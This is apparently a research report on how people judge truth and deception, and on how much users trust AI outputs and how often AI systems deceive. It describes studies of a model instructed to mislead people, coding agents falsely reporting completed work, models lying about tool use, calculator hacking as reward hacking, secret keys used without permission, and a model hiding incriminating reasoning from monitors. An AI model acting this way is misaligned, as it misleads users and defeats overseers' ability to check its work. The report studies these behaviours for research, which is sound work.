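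Lie accuracy is "below chance" only because people judge messages deceptive less often than a fair coin toss would. A fairer comparison is with someone who ignores the messages and answers "honest" at random 57% of the time. That person would judge 57% of truths and 43% of lies correctly. Real judges get 61% and 47%, which is four percentage points better on both.

These calculations don't work for a set with unequal numbers of honest and deceptive messages. The judge in the earlier example, who faced 90 honest messages and 10 deceptive ones, was right 76% of the time and said "honest" 78% of the time. With those figures, the equation for T would give 1.04, which is impossible.

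### Discrimination and threshold

Two judges can differ in how well they tell truths from lies, or in how much evidence they want before they call something a lie. Signal detection theory measures these two differences separately.

In this theory, each message gives the judge a weak or strong impression of dishonesty. The strengths of these impressions form a bell curve for honest messages and a second bell curve of the same width, a little further towards the dishonest end, for deceptive ones. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is called d′ ("d prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell truths from lies.

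The judge also has a threshold, and calls a message deceptive if the impression is stronger than that. Write c for the distance from the peak of the honest curve to the threshold. Truth accuracy is then the share of the honest curve below c, and lie accuracy is the share of the deceptive curve above it. In symbols,

T = Φ(c) and L = Φ(d′ − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its peak. Let z be the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a distance. Adding the two distances cancels the threshold:

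d′ = z(T) + z(L).

For T = 0.61, z is 0.28, and for L = 0.47 it is −0.08, so d′ is about 0.20. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. These values are so small that if someone picked one honest and one deceptive message at random, the deceptive one would seem more dishonest only about 56% of the time.

The table shows the effect of moving a judge's threshold while d′ stays at 0.20. The accuracy and truth bias are for an evenly split set.

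| Threshold (c) | Truth accuracy (T) | Lie accuracy (L) | Accuracy (A) | Truth bias (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 0.28 (the average judge) | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| −0.52 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Lie accuracy rises from 14% to 77% without the judge getting any better at telling lies from truths. A manager who compared judges only by how many lies they caught would think the one in the bottom row was more than five times as good as the one in the top row.

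Real groups of judges seem to differ in much this way. Bond and DePaulo found that groups that judged lies more accurately tended to judge truths less accurately (r = −0.53), and attributed this mainly to differences in threshold. After allowing for chance variation, they found that groups differed nearly twice as much in how often they said "honest" as in how often they were right. How often a group said "honest" was unrelated to its accuracy (r = −0.008).

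The truth bias therefore barely lowers people's accuracy in these experiments. Bond and DePaulo calculate that a judge with a d′ of 0.24 would get 54.79% right with the best possible threshold. The groups they compared this with averaged 54.45%. This fits the 1990 result, in which a warning changed people's threshold but not their accuracy.

A simpler measure of discrimination is T + L − 1. It is zero for anyone who ignores the messages and one for a perfect judge, and it requires no assumption about bell curves. For the average judge, it is 0.61 + 0.47 − 1, or 0.08. However, it shrinks when the threshold is extreme. In the top row of the table it is only 0.04, though d′ is the same.

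Bond and DePaulo resist the conclusion that people can hardly detect lies. They calculate a third measure, d, which takes the difference between how often people believe truths and lies and divides it by the spread *between judges*. It is about 0.40, larger than more than half of the effects that social psychologists study. However, each judge's score usually averages over many messages, which evens out luck, so the spread between judges shrinks and d grows. It is a reasonable measure of whether people have any ability to detect lies, but d′, which is tiny, is a better guide for someone judging a single message.

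### Why truths and lies are hard to tell apart

Training could help judges who look for the wrong signs of lying, but not if there are hardly any signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the signs people rely on with those that actually accompany lies and found that the two match quite well.

Liars give somewhat fewer details than honest people, with a correlation of −0.20 between lying and the number of details. Judges are right to distrust statements with few details (the correlation between judged deception and the number of details is −0.37), but the cue is weak. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that lie detection would improve more if the differences between liars and truth-tellers were larger. In signal detection terms, the distributions for lies and truths overlap because the messages themselves are similar,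 and a judge needs better evidence to distinguish them.

Levine explains the slightly above-chance accuracy differently. He thinks most people lie undetectably, while a few lie so badly that they usually give themselves away. Suppose judges always catch these transparent liars and treat every other lie exactly as they treat the truth. They would then call 39% of the other lies deceptive, because they call 39% of true statements deceptive. For lie accuracy to reach 47%, about 13% of the lies would have to come from transparent liars.

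Both explanations fit the average figures, but they imply very different results for a cautious judge. Suppose a judge wrongly accuses only 1% of honest speakers. With two bell curves and a d′ of 0.20, this judge would catch about 2% of lies. With a few transparent liars, the judge would catch about 14%, because even a cautious judge can spot the obvious lies. The difference matters a great deal when lies are rare and a judge has to avoid false alarms. One pair of figures for T and L isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would need to measure the same judges at several thresholds, for example by asking how confident they are in each verdict.

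### Four unusual judges

A judge who always says "honest" has a truth accuracy of 1 and a lie accuracy of 0. On an even set, this judge is right half the time, has the largest possible truth bias and shows no discrimination. A reviewer who approves every change without opening a log gets the same scores. This reviewer might tell good reports from bad ones very well if prompted to look at the log, but T and L would not measure that ability because they describe only the verdicts. The formula for d′ is also undefined here, because it would add positive infinity to negative infinity.

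A lie-biased judge might get 40% of truths and 70% of lies right. On a set with equal numbers of truths and lies, this judge calls only 35% of messages honest, and the veracity effect is reversed. The judge is still right 55% of the time, slightly more often than the average person, so a lie-biased judge isn't necessarily bad at detecting lies.

Bond and DePaulo found a mild lie bias among people who watched silent videos of speakers with a strong motive to be believed. These judges called 46.84% of the messages honest, compared with 54.44% when the speakers had no such motive. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who are afraid of being disbelieved look more like the popular idea of a liar, even when they are telling the truth. If so, both bell curves would shift towards the dishonest end while the judges' threshold stayed the same. A low B can therefore reflect how the speakers look as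 well as how strict the judges are.

It would be much stranger for a judge to call truths deceptive more often than lies, so that T + L − 1 fell below zero. Such a judge would do better by reversing every verdict. In 2020 Stel and colleagues reported something like this in people they had made distrustful, who rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. They attributed this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts that explanation because signs such as looking away are close to useless, and relying on a useless sign should lower accuracy only to chance. He thinks a result that far below chance requires an unusual sample of speakers, with too many smooth liars and awkward honest people. This could easily happen by accident, since most experiments use fewer speakers than judges.

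Suppose two reviewers each check 100 agent reports, half of them deceptive. The first correctly judges 80% of the honest reports and 30% of the deceptive ones, and the second correctly judges 30% of the honest reports and 80% of the deceptive ones. Each judges 55 reports correctly and has a d′ of about 0.32. But the first approves 35 deceptive reports and rejects 10 honest ones, while the second approves 10 deceptive reports and rejects 35 honest ones. Anyone choosing between them has to know how harmful each kind of mistake is and how many of the reports they will see outside the test are deceptive.

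## Whether people presume that an AI is honest

Someone had asked those two reviewers to judge every report, but people who read a chatbot's answer or an agent's report usually get no such request. Truth-default theory also grew out of research on what people tell one another, so it may not describe how they treat AI outputs.

Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, argues that people do presume that an AI is honest. The essay opens with students who used references that an AI model had made up. Levine thinks that most information is accurate enough and that fact-checking is the best way to find out when it isn't. But people in the truth default don't think to check, which leaves them open to misinformation, including from AI systems.

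That is a prediction from the theory. A direct test would repeat Clare's experiments with an AI, asking people to read a chatbot's answers and list their thoughts before anyone mentioned honesty. The experiments described below instead measured what people do with an AI's answers, which is easier to observe.

### Presuming accuracy and presuming honesty

A student who copies an AI's invented reference presumes that the AI is accurate, because she assumes that the cited work exists. She is wrong, but the invented reference shows that the AI was dishonest only if the model's own reasoning or records indicated that the work was made up.

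People can presume that an AI is honest without presuming that it is accurate. A developer who expects a coding agent to make plenty of mistakes may check its code but still trust its account of its own work, never wondering whether it ran the tests it says it ran.

Nearly all the research concerns accuracy. When someone accepts a wrong answer, researchers can see that she thought it was right, but not whether she considered that the AI might be deceiving her. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating judgments of accuracy from judgments of honesty. In its first experiment, some participants discussed four questions with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to mislead them. The model argued for the wrong answer every time, and participants learned the right answer after each conversation.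 After a fifth conversation, a survey asked why the AI might have said incorrect things. On a seven-point scale, participants rated honest error at 5.7 and an instruction to mislead at 5.9.

So people who knew the AI was unreliable could not tell whether it was mistaken or deceptive. They were willing to consider deceit when a survey suggested it, but the survey cannot show whether they had thought of it during the conversations.

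### How often people accept wrong answers

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with the same design. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

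In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them adopted the AI's answer if its first four had been right, and 61% did so if all four had been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and they adopted the AI's fifth answer about equally often whether the first four had been right (90%) or wrong (89%).

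The fifth question in those experiments was one the participant had felt unsure about, so changing the answer was easy. The third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of the students and one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 21% and the one that had always been right persuaded 67%.

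These participants had more reason for doubt than most users. The consent form told them that the study involved some deception, and the instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically. Levine counts a warning as a trigger, yet these warnings seem to have had little effect.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. When the adviser disagreed with participants on the first question, 83% of those with an AI adviser switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those with a human adviser. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it. Trust in the AI started high and fell only when feedback gave people a reason to lower it, as we would expect if trust were the default.

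Two other results show that people did not simply believe whatever the AI told them. On the first question in the first two experiments, the AI persuaded 84% of the participants it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so people did use what they knew. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer. On the final question, the message persuaded 17% of those who saw it, while a conversation persuaded 42% of those who had one. If people passively accepted AI outputs, the message should have worked nearly as well as the conversation. Much of what Jones and colleagues measured is therefore the effect of fluent argument on people who were weighing it.

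In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to consult a chatbot while taking an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The chatbot gave either the correct answer or a confident wrong one, and participants did not know this (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In one experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

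In another of the experiments, half of the 450 participants received a small bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, but they still accepted most of it.

One defence of these participants is that following chatbots is sensible because they are usually right. A later study tried to rule this out by using a model that usually got the questions wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27% without the AI to 9% with it, and that the share of people willing to admit they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. The defence still holds, because participants who had no way of knowing how bad this model was could reasonably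 have judged it by the better ones they had used before. That would be an informed guess of the kind Street describes, even though it turned out to be wrong.

### How often people check

In surveys and interviews, people describe themselves as fairly careful with AI answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) measured agreement with the statement "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise", which is almost a truth default, but about accuracy rather than honesty. The average response was 3.10, near the middle of the scale. People agreed slightly more that they often double-checked answers (3.41), and 38.9% said that high stakes prompted them to. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot commonly said that they would have to check any answer with real consequences. Many would have checked it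 with the same search engines that they thought Copilot had used to produce it.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites two other surveys with less encouraging results. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it. In the other, by EY, fewer than one in three users verified it.

Records of behaviour are closer to the second picture. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and recorded how they used the cited sources. ChatGPT's sources got the most attention, but students moved the cursor over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students are too few for precise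 figures, but they had explicit instructions to assess accuracy, and people without such instructions would presumably check less.

It also matters whether the answers people check are the wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw ordinary AI answers did not check wrong ones significantly more often than correct ones. These answers seem to have contained no cues about which ones needed checking. When the display marked how uncertain the AI was about particular relationships in its answer, participants clicked on links for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of correct ones.

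The gap between what people say and what they do is similar to one among Clare's participants, who appeared more vigilant in their questionnaires than in their thought lists.

### Who notices misreported work

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions from real work, in which nobody had asked the developers to look for problems. They found 16,118 problems that developers had raised with their agents. In 22.6% of these, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This share grew over time, even as problems overall became rarer.

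Users who caught a false report had often seen something that contradicted it. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place, and the user noticed that the original request still showed conflicts. In the case of the miscounted to-do files, the user asked how six could suddenly have become fourteen. Both cases fit Levine's account of triggers, but they include only false reports that somebody caught.

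Nobody has directly measured how many unfaithful claims go unnoticed, but combining the two studies gives a rough lower limit on how many go unchallenged. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from the SWE-chat collection, checked at most one report in each, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 sessions (32%). They also took 1,221 complaints about inaccurate self-reports from Tang's data. Even if each complaint came from a different session, developers complained in only 21% of the collection's 5,785 sessions. On these figures, at least one session in nine contained an unfaithful claim that no developer challenged.

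This estimate could be off in either direction. Checking more than one report per session would have found more unfaithful claims, while Tang and colleagues' method missed some complaints. Developers may also have noticed a false claim and fixed the problem without complaining, or not cared. And since "unfaithful" includes honest errors, the estimate measures trust in agents' accuracy more than trust in their honesty.

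Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. Because developers object so often, the false reports they let through are more striking.

### Evidence of distrust

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, report the clearest result in the other direction. In November 2023 they showed 897 Canadian adults eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and asked whether the event had ever happened. Four items were genuine, and the researchers had made the other four with AI tools. Participants judged 46% of the items genuine, so as a group they were slightly lie-biased.

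Before judging, a third of the participants watched a two-minute video on how people can use generative AI to fake a news story, with Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes as the example. Another third watched a video on using the same tools to make art, and the rest saw no video. The disinformation video raised the odds of a "fake" verdict by 16% compared with no video. The art video had a smaller effect that could have been chance. Neither video made people better at telling fake news from genuine news, and the added suspicion applied to both kinds of news. This matches what McCornack and Levine found in 1990.

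Tulin and colleagues suggest that theorists may need to reconsider whether people believe by default, at least online. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) likewise suggests that fluent AI text may be weakening this default. Tulin and colleagues' experiment only weakly supports their suggestion. They say that even the people who saw no video had a small bias towards "fake", but the confidence interval for that group's bias includes zero. They also asked everyone whether each event had happened, so the result concerns prompted judgements, not the truth default.

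The study also concerns a different relationship from the one between a user and her AI assistant, because its participants were judging news from unknown senders who might have used AI to forge it. A person can distrust pictures on social media and still believe her own assistant's report about a file it has just edited.

Some people distrust chatbots themselves. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 31 participants volunteered that they distrusted chatbots by default, 19 volunteered that they trusted them, and 149 did not mention trust. One of the 31 said that chatbots "were mostly wrong", which is a complaint about accuracy rather than honesty.

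It is less clear whether people distrust a message merely because they believe it comes from an AI. Jones and colleagues describe older research in which people trusted computer advice too little in some circumstances and too much in others. Their fourth experiment provides a small test. People who had talked to a human could not tell whether the adviser was a human or an AI, and 53% of them thought it was an AI. Those people were persuaded about as often as the ones who thought the adviser was human.

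Together, the experiments make it likely that most people presume an AI's answers are accurate when they have no feedback and know little about the subject. It is reasonable to infer that they also presume the AI is honest, because people seldom think about deceit in general, but researchers have not yet tested this.

### Is the presumption reasonable? Most messages are honest

In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could trust what anyone said and people would "bog down in uncertainty". His defence of the truth default and the research on how lies come to light yield four premises: most messages are honest, people lie for reasons that others can often see, constant doubt would do more harm than occasional deceit, and lies tend to come out later. These are observations about people, so each needs new support before it can justify believing an AI.

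The first premise applies best to AI. Researchers have found deceptive outputs in well under one percent of cases in ordinary chatbot use. Developers also train models to be honest. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's standard that its model Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". The standard is only an aim, but it gives a reason to expect deception to stay rare.

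However, an average over all messages may not apply to the one that matters. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 37% of work reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Many of those claims were errors, so the figure does not refute the premise about honesty, but it does show that presuming accuracy is much riskier for work reports than for safer material such as well-known facts. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented when questions were about topics with a broad scientific consensus.

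A further objection is that people's honesty changes slowly, while developers replace their models every few months, so a user who learned to trust one model may soon be talking to a different one. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the new model may be more honest rather than less.

### Motives that others can see

In Levine's model, listeners project a motive onto the speaker, which is harder when the speaker is an AI. A coding agent has no salary to protect, so a user may conclude that it has no reason to mislead anyone. Whatever leads it to make a false report comes from its training or its instructions, which the user usually can't see. Jones and colleagues' participants had never read the prompt that made the model mislead them, and they couldn't distinguish its deception from ignorance.

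The counterargument is that users don't need to see a motive if they know whether false reports usually overstate or understate success. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. They also point out that a training process that rewards claims of success could reinforce this tendency. A user who knows about the tendency can be warier of "everything works" than of "I couldn't finish", much as people doubt denials more than confessions.

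The tendency towards overstatement was measured, but only in 339 claims that users had challenged, and users may be more likely to notice that a program doesn't work than that an explanation is wrong. How far training causes the tendency is still unsettled. Whether users could learn to exploit it is also unsettled, since nobody in these studies tried to teach them.

### The cost of doubt

Levine calls checking every incoming message "an unthinkable burden", which is hard to dispute for conversation between people. With AI outputs, the burden depends on what the check is for. Suppose that checking an agent's report takes one minute and always reveals any problem, and that one report in 500 is deceptive. A developer who checks every report spends an average of 500 minutes for each deception found, which is worthwhile only if missing a deception would do more harm than losing eight hours of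 work. But the same check also finds honest errors. If 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim, the developer finds one about every three minutes.

So it can make sense to check an agent's work routinely while presuming that the agent is honest. Real checks often take far longer than a minute, and a developer who repeats all of an agent's work gains nothing by delegating it. However, a developer can search an agent's log to see whether it ran the tests without causing the resentment that a colleague may feel when asked to prove that she ran them.

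Researchers have measured parts of this trade-off. Tulin and colleagues showed that a general warning reduces belief in genuine news without making people better at telling it from false news. Yang and colleagues found that once a user had challenged a false claim, sorting it out took a median of three user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer. In these exchanges, 40% of user messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. Nobody has measured the harm from false reports that users never challenged, and the premise depends on that figure. It may be close to nothing in a chat about history, but could be very large in a change to a billing program.

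### Whether lies come out later

If the last premise is true and lies eventually come to light, the damage from believing them is limited, and people who expect to be caught have a reason not to lie.

Some features of AI make falsehoods more likely to be discovered. An agent's log remains after the work is done, and broken software tends to fail where someone can see it. Other people may also have reasons to check. In a court case described by Inforrm (2025), the defence lawyers looked up the other side's authorities and found they were fabricated. The court ordered the lawyer who had cited them to pay personally for the time this took.

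But few users have an opponent who checks their sources. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on AI advice is often late or ambiguous, and that some questions never get a settled answer. Agents also rarely correct problems unprompted. Tang and colleagues saw a visible resolution in only 9.3% of the problems they recorded, and in 91.5% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. These figures exclude reports that nobody questioned.

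The case for the second job, deterrence, rests entirely on argument. Anthropic's standard, as *Constitutional adapters* quotes it, describes Claude as being in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people that even a well-meant lie could damage trust in everything it says later. This gives the developer a strong reason to want an honest model. A person caught lying remembers it and her reputation suffers, but a model that deceives a user may retain nothing from the conversation. Discovery then changes the model's behaviour only if the developer learns of the deception and acts on it, or if the people who rate the model's answers during training catch it.

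## How often people lie and how often AI systems deceive

The less often an AI deceives, the more sense it makes to presume it is honest. Published rates of AI deception range from under 0.1% to over 90%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. The usual estimate of how often people lie was also misleading for years, because it was an average and hardly anyone lied at close to that rate.

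### What a base rate depends on

The base rate of deception, even for the same model, depends on which messages researchers include, what they count as one message and how they identify deceptive ones.

The measured rate of deception can vary greatly with the choice of messages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report published in August 2025, gives two figures for an earlier model, o3. A monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive in conversations representative of ordinary use. In a test that asked o3 about images but left the images out, 87% of its responses were deceptive.

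Rates also depend on whether researchers count individual claims or whole responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of o3's factual claims were wrong, but 22.0% of its responses had at least one major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, the two figures were almost the same (4.5% and 4.8%), so there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. These are errors rather than deception, but counts of deception can differ in the same way.

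Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, show how much the measured rate of deception depends on the method of detection. They had language models play persuasive roles, such as a nutritionist or a charity worker, and had an AI judge score the same dialogues in several ways. In yes-or-no judgments, the judge labeled 12% of the nutritionist's statements as deceptive and 19% as containing false information. When it rated how deceptive the statements were on a five-point scale, the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.44. This is an average degree of deceptiveness, so it does not mean that 44% of the statements were deceptive. The paper's headline figure, that models deceived in about 26% of turns, matches the yes-or-no measure of deception averaged over four tasks. The study tested old models, such as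 GPT-3.5.

The measured rate of deception also depends on how a detector treats doubtful cases. The monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* must check an answer against ten innocent explanations, including open persuasion and harmless omission, before flagging it. It must return "none" unless the evidence clearly favours deception. A monitor that flagged doubtful cases as deceptive would report a higher rate for the same answers.

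### A few prolific liars

In diary studies from the 1990s, members of the public averaged one lie a day and students averaged two. According to Scientific American, this became the benchmark finding and helped lead many researchers to assume lying was common.

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. They reported 1,646 lies, a mean of 1.65 per person, which is in line with the diaries. But 60% of people reported no lies, so the median was zero. Half of the lies came from 5.3% of the participants. Those 53 people told about 15 lies each, while the others who reported lying told a little over two each.

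Chance alone would not produce such a lopsided result. If everyone were equally prone to lying and lied at random, with an average of 1.65 lies a day, only about 19% of people would tell no lies on a given day, and roughly one in 100,000 would tell ten or more. Serota uses this kind of random pattern to separate everyday liars from prolific ones. Oakland University reports that the cut-off for prolific liars is more than two lies a day in the United States and more than four in the United Kingdom.

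A survey about a single day can't show whether the 5% are habitual liars or ordinary people who lied unusually often that day. In a study published in 2022, Levine and colleagues had 630 people keep diaries of their lies for three months. They recorded 116,336 lies, or about two per person per day. HealthDay quotes Levine as saying that the top 1% told more than 15 a day, "day in, day out", so those six or so people must have told at least 7% of all the lies. Some people, then, do lie prolifically for months. In 2024, Serota, Levine and other colleagues reported similarly long tails in seven studies from five continents.

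All these figures depend on people reporting their own lies. People may forget small lies, be ashamed of large ones, or not count a misleading truth as a lie. A few people who exaggerate could also account for some of the long tail. In defence of the method, Serota and Levine (2014) cite work by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, which found that self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. That is good evidence that people who report more lies do lie more, but weaker evidence about how many lies people tell. If everyone left out half of their lies, the correlation would stay the same but the true mean would be 3.3 a day.

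A base rate also has to account for how much people say, which lies per day doesn't. Telling 1.65 lies a day is a base rate of 3.3% for someone who sends 50 messages a day and 0.33% for someone who sends 500. The skew in how much people lie matters more to a listener than either figure, because believing everyone works well with most speakers on most days but much worse with a prolific liar.

### Replaying real conversations

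For AI, the best evidence about ordinary use comes from Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT. They wanted to predict, before OpenAI released a new model, how often it would misbehave. Developers' tests for this can miss situations that real users create, and models can often detect that they are being tested.

Researchers can forecast how often a new model will misbehave by replaying old conversations with it. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply, and AI graders check it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model to show how accurate the forecast was.

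The second step measures how often a model deceives real users, which makes the study useful for more than forecasting. The 1.3 million conversations included about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and about 200,000 with each of three predecessors. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for the categories that involve deception.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
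|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claimed background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

Concealed uncertainty means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. In calculator hacking, a model uses a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers intended.

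The most common category of deception made up only about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies. Williams and colleagues do not give a total, and adding up the rows of their table could count some replies twice, because one reply can both invent a fact and hide uncertainty. The share of replies that the graders found deceptive was between 0.32%, if the categories overlapped as much as possible, and 1.1%, if they never overlapped. That is between about one reply in 310 and one in 90.

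### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The best forecast in the paper's table was for lying about tools. It was within 5% of GPT-5.4's actual rate, which was more than triple GPT-5.2's.

Other forecasts were less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the actual rate, while GPT-5.2's old rate was fairly close. Across all twenty categories, including those unrelated to honesty, the replay method did not significantly outperform the no-change assumption for GPT-5.4. It did better where rates changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

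The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. It occurred in about one in 2,800 replies, while the forecast was about one in 59,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay set-up and the live product. To check this, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap had to come from the set-up and not from a change in what users asked. They estimate that without this gap, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, but it is an estimate of how well an improved method would work.

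The team also revised some of its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates.

### What the actual rates leave out

The actual rates don't depend on the replays, but they come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the rates don't cover a case like the agent that claimed to have tested the billing program.

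A rate is also an average over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions after release.

The study could miss very rare deception. Besides counting known kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds. They assumed that their search would find anything that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 sampled conversations. Something with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 such samples, so about 0.003% was the lowest rate they could be confident of detecting. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4.

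The weak point is the assumption that the search finds everything that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this is that the search would have found calculator hacking in an earlier model, where it was fairly common. OpenAI says it can measure the rate of a known behaviour down to about one in 200,000 messages. It adds that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, so developers still need tests that provoke rare failures.

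The graders' dependence on the model's reasoning is harder to fix. If a model knew that a fact was false but didn't write this down, the graders would see at most an ordinary error, and the count would be too low. The count could also be too high, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing users' personal details from conversations may make graders see fabricated facts where there are none. These possible errors make the largest number in the table one of the least certain.

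Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, and hid the model's reasoning from the graders. Forecasts for the misalignment categories, which include all the deceptive ones, were wrong by a factor of 3.1 on average, compared with 2.5 when the graders could read the reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that graders can manage without the reasoning for some categories, such as claims about tools, which they can check against the tools' output. I still expect them to struggle with fabricated facts.

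### Figures from the system cards

The GPT-5 system card reports higher rates for ordinary use. OpenAI defines deception there much as this report does. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking, compared with 4.8% for o3.

OpenAI sorted a set of conversations into deceptive and honest, then tested the monitor on them. About 81% of the conversations the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive ones. If it did equally well on real traffic, its false flags and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true rate for GPT-5 would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%. But the share of flags that are correct falls as deception becomes rarer, so it may be lower than 81% in ordinary conversations.

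OpenAI used different graders and categories for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so the reported deception rates of 2.1% and about 1% or less don't show that deception fell. Some of what it counted in 2025 was also minor. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, leaving out citations that its instructions required, but often there was no relevant source to cite. By the time of the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI also reported needless requests for confirmation as deceptive, though many people would call them merely annoying.

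OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has newer figures for coding agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with another AI model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor then scored each result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. None of Astra's results scored 4, and 0.063% scored 3, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Another 13.62% scored 1 or 2. Including these minor cases makes the misalignment rate more than 200 times as high.

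The monitor checked for eleven kinds of misalignment, so neither number is a rate of deception. All four severe examples in the card involve access or permissions, such as using a secret key without asking, and none is a false report to the user. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as examples of low-severity cases, so the 13.62% probably includes much of the deception. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that false claims are common in coding agents' reports.

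Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had severe flags on 0.135% of the same tasks and minor ones on 19.46%. But the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to deception that the monitor missed. This is more of a worry for subtly misleading reports than for destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognise without the reasoning.

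### Scenarios built to elicit deception

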